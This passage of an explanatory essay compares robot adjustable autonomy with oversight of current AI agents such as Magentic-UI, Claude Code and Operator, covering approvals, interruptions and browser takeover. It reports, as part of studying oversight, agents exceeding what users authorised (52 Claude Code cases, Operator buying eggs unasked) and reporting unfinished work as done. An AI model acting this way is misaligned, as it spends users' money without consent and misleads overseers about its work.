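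The new version chose a strategy for each meeting based on its importance and the user's location. Users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. The software would not postpone the same meeting a fourth time, and users could add their own rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime.

Ten people used the assistants heavily between June and December 2000. The software monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users it made at least half of the meeting delays automatically. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes happened again, but they were evaluating their own system. Some users also adapted to it by arriving a minute or two early in case it treated them as late.

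### From the plan to the browser

Users of current agents can step in at several points, which correspond roughly to those on NASA's TaskBoard:

| What the user controls | Example in an agent | Nearest equivalent on the TaskBoard |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Editing the list of steps before work starts | Changing the schedule and clicking "Replan" |
| One action | Approving a single command | Answering the question before a primitive step |
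| A class of actions | Allowing all edits to one project's files | Making all arm movements autonomous |
| The work itself | Taking over the agent's browser | Choosing "manual" and moving the arm |
| The whole run | Interrupting or stopping the agent | Stopping the current activity |

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. It first shows the user a plan of short written steps, which she can edit, accept or replace by asking for a new plan (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). A lead program called the Orchestrator then works through the steps much as a robot's sequencer would. In each round it checks whether the plan still makes sense, whether the current step is finished and which program should act next. If the plan has to change, it asks the user to approve the new one.

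The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, as 3T's sequencer did. Following a short written description, it does so to clarify the task, to get past a test that only a person can pass, or to get help when the other programs are stuck. Mozannar and colleagues chose the description's wording by trying out the system, because they had no data showing when an interruption was justified.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Magentic-UI asks more selectively. Its developers marked uploading a file as always irreversible and scrolling as never irreversible. A click might open a menu or place an order, so a second language model judges whether it needs approval.

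Claude Code's users can also permit a class of actions in advance. In a hypothetical job, the agent makes 70 edits to project files, runs the same tests 28 times and uploads its work to a shared server twice. If each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends nearly 17 minutes on them. If she allows the edits and tests in advance, only the uploads need approval, and she can spend a minute on each. This works much like the breakpoints that the 3T group asked for in 1997.

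Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that lets the agent edit files inside the project without asking. The user can review those edits later through version control. Other software checks riskier actions, and if it blocks three in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without a screen and has no way to ask, the program ends the run.

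When a user doesn't reply, a programming agent can reasonably stop, since nobody is sitting in a meeting room and the harm from waiting may grow slowly. An agent holding a theatre seat that expires in ten minutes is closer to Friday's position. It could ask early and extend the reservation if the website allows that, but buying the seat without an answer would spend the user's money. Applying Scerri and colleagues' model to current agents is an inference, since they did not test it.

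Taking over the browser is mainly useful for entering information that the user doesn't want to share. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* says that its browser agent asks the user to take over to enter passwords or payment details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users of Operator's successor don't have to wait to be asked, and can interrupt, take control of the browser or stop the task at any point. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that a "Watch Mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive. The newer *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises people to keep to public websites that require no sign-in or payment, which removes Operator's two main reasons for a takeover.

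OpenAI trained Operator to ask for approval before significant actions such as placing an order, so the safeguard depends partly on the model recognising when an action is significant. AARP cites a newspaper columnist's report that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Magentic-UI's fixed rule for uploads doesn't depend on this judgement, but developers can write such rules only for actions whose effects they know beforehand.

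### What people approve and what they catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who have seen many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most of the actions may have been fine.

The share of actions a user approves does not show how well they catch harmful ones. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times and five of the actions would do harm. A careful user who refuses those five and two harmless ones has the same 93 per cent approval rate as a careless user who refuses seven harmless actions and approves all five harmful ones. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know which actions were harmful, for example by inserting some deliberate mistakes and counting how many the user refused.

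Anthropic has some evidence that people catch mistakes. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to go beyond what its user had authorised. In some, an employee refused the action. In others, somebody flagged it only afterwards, though the employee may never have been asked to approve it. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases were of each kind, so the collection doesn't show how often approval catches errors.

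People also sometimes notice an agent's mistake and don't correct it. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. The participants had it order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. One saw that it had found only five of six recipes and decided this was good enough. Another saw that it was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and trusted the result anyway. Six participants thought adding an item to a shopping basket didn't need approval, while several wanted to approve payments. Some also wanted an option besides yes and no that would let them tell the agent what to do instead.

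Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

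Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without approvals, while a beginner who refuses a command may not need to interrupt.

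In about a third of interruptions, people wanted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, people already had enough help to continue alone. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are preventing more harm.

Claude Code also stops on its own. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the stops and tasks, and cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

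### Help during long tasks

More capable agents still sometimes need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers gave to programming agents. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

The figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help, because a person might intervene to rescue a task or just because they changed their mind. It also leaves out tasks that failed despite the help. An automatic classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

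Anthropic's internal data suggest that agents' need for help can fall quickly. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled. But people may use the time they save to run more agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, so people could not have watched all of it.

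Even occasional help adds up when one person supervises several agents. Suppose a researcher runs four agents, and each needs 15 minutes of her time every two hours. Together they take up half her day. If she spends ten of each agent's 15 minutes finding out what it has been doing, a display that halves that time would save her 20 minutes every two hours, without any improvement in the agents.

Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure how much such help improves an agent's answers, using a second language model in place of the user. They gave this simulated user a human-written plan for each of 162 test questions and told it to guide the agent without revealing the answer. Magentic-UI's share of correct answers rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although it asked for help with only 10 per cent of the questions. The help in those cases can't account for the whole gain, because the simulated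 user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer to 18 per cent of the questions. A real person might also answer slowly or incorrectly.

### Where the comparison with robots holds

Scerri and colleagues cited Dorais and colleagues' work on Mars robots and applied adjustable autonomy to office software, so research on robots and software agents has a direct historical link. For current agents, the comparison with robots is mostly inferred from similar designs. Magentic-UI's plan, approvals and browser takeover correspond to a robot's planner, its sequencer's questions and manual control of its arm. Magentic-UI's designers also had to deal with a familiar difficulty when the user gives control back.

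Magentic-UI asks a user who has taken over the browser to tell the agent about any changes she made. She may not realise what information the agent needs, which was also a problem with the reports that the 3T group wanted from people. OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots while the user is in control, which protects her passwords but deliberately leaves the agent with less information about what she did. Afterwards the agent tries to continue from its earlier state, but it may have to restart the run or ask her again, according to the help article *ChatGPT agent*.

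In StationWorld, by contrast, the robot's monitors kept running while a person moved its arm. A browser agent can look at the page when it regains control, and that may be enough if the user only signed in. If she also changed the delivery address on an earlier page, the current page may not show the change.

An agent that works on files can check for changes faster and more exactly than a robot can by searching a workbench with a camera. Suppose the agent has read a program containing a function called "total", and the user renames the function "net_total" while the agent waits for approval. The agent's next edit may use the old name and call a function that no longer exists. Software can prevent this by comparing the current file with the copy the agent last read, and having the agent read it again if they differ. But this check finds only changes in the files, so the agent could still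 repeat an email that the user has already sent.

### Where it breaks down

A user who lets a robot do all its own arm movements has a fairly good idea of what she has permitted, because "grasp with the left arm" describes a narrow movement whose result a sensor can check. Letting a language-model agent run all commands does not give her this knowledge, since "run a command" can mean listing some files or deleting them all. Even when an agent has a fixed list of actions, as in a browser, the effect of a click depends on the page. The nearest thing to a robot's primitive step is a narrow permission, such as running one particular test program.

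Agents also lack the event monitors that let 3T's sequencer confirm a grasp. In Magentic-UI, a language model judges whether each step is finished. Some tasks supply an independent signal. In one set of browser puzzles, the page reveals a password when the agent succeeds, so until the password appears, the agent can tell that it hasn't finished. Most of the other test questions had no such signal, and the agent had to judge when to stop. An agent can therefore report success on unfinished work, as happened with the five recipes.

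Programmers can add their own checks, such as a test that a program gives the right result or a second query to confirm that a booking exists. Bonasso advised designing for full autonomy and then relaxing it. This advice would favour writing such checks even if a person is going to approve the work, because they would also help the person judge it. Checks are harder to write for a task like "find the best hotel", where the user may not have decided what "best" means.

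An agent's speed also makes it harder to supervise. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests, an agent's actions typically came about five seconds apart. If a user needs 15 seconds to understand each action, she needs 15 minutes to follow five minutes of the agent's work. She could keep up if the agent waited for her approval before every action, but each action would then take 20 seconds instead of five.

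On the other hand, a software agent can usually stop safely, unlike a walking robot in mid-step. Many of its actions are also easy to reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and run the task again from there, which isn't possible for a robot that has dropped a contaminated part. So it makes sense to let a software agent attempt more without approval than a robot in a nuclear plant, and to save the user's attention for actions like sending a payment.

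### Coming back to a task

Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires a person to be in a position to intervene but doesn't require them to approve every action. The experiments on operators who had only been watching automation suggest that a stop button is not enough, because the person also has to understand what has happened.

Four participants in the Magentic-UI study found it easy to see where the agent had got to when they returned to a task, and one of them credited the agent's summaries. Two found it difficult, including one who said it was hard to go back after missing the moment when something happened. The study was too small to show how common either experience is, and it didn't measure how long people took.

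The robot experiments suggest that an interface could alert the user when an agent's run has lasted much longer than usual, as Carnegie Mellon's software treated an overlong attempt as a failure. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs 237 seconds. Some slow runs would still succeed, so the alert should let the user check on the agent without stopping it.

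When she does look, the interface could replay the last few screens before showing her the current one. Carnegie Mellon's replays needed only a few seconds of video, but the right length for an agent might be quite different, because the cause of its trouble can have happened much earlier. If an agent searched the wrong website an hour ago, a ten-second replay may show only correct typing and miss the mistake.
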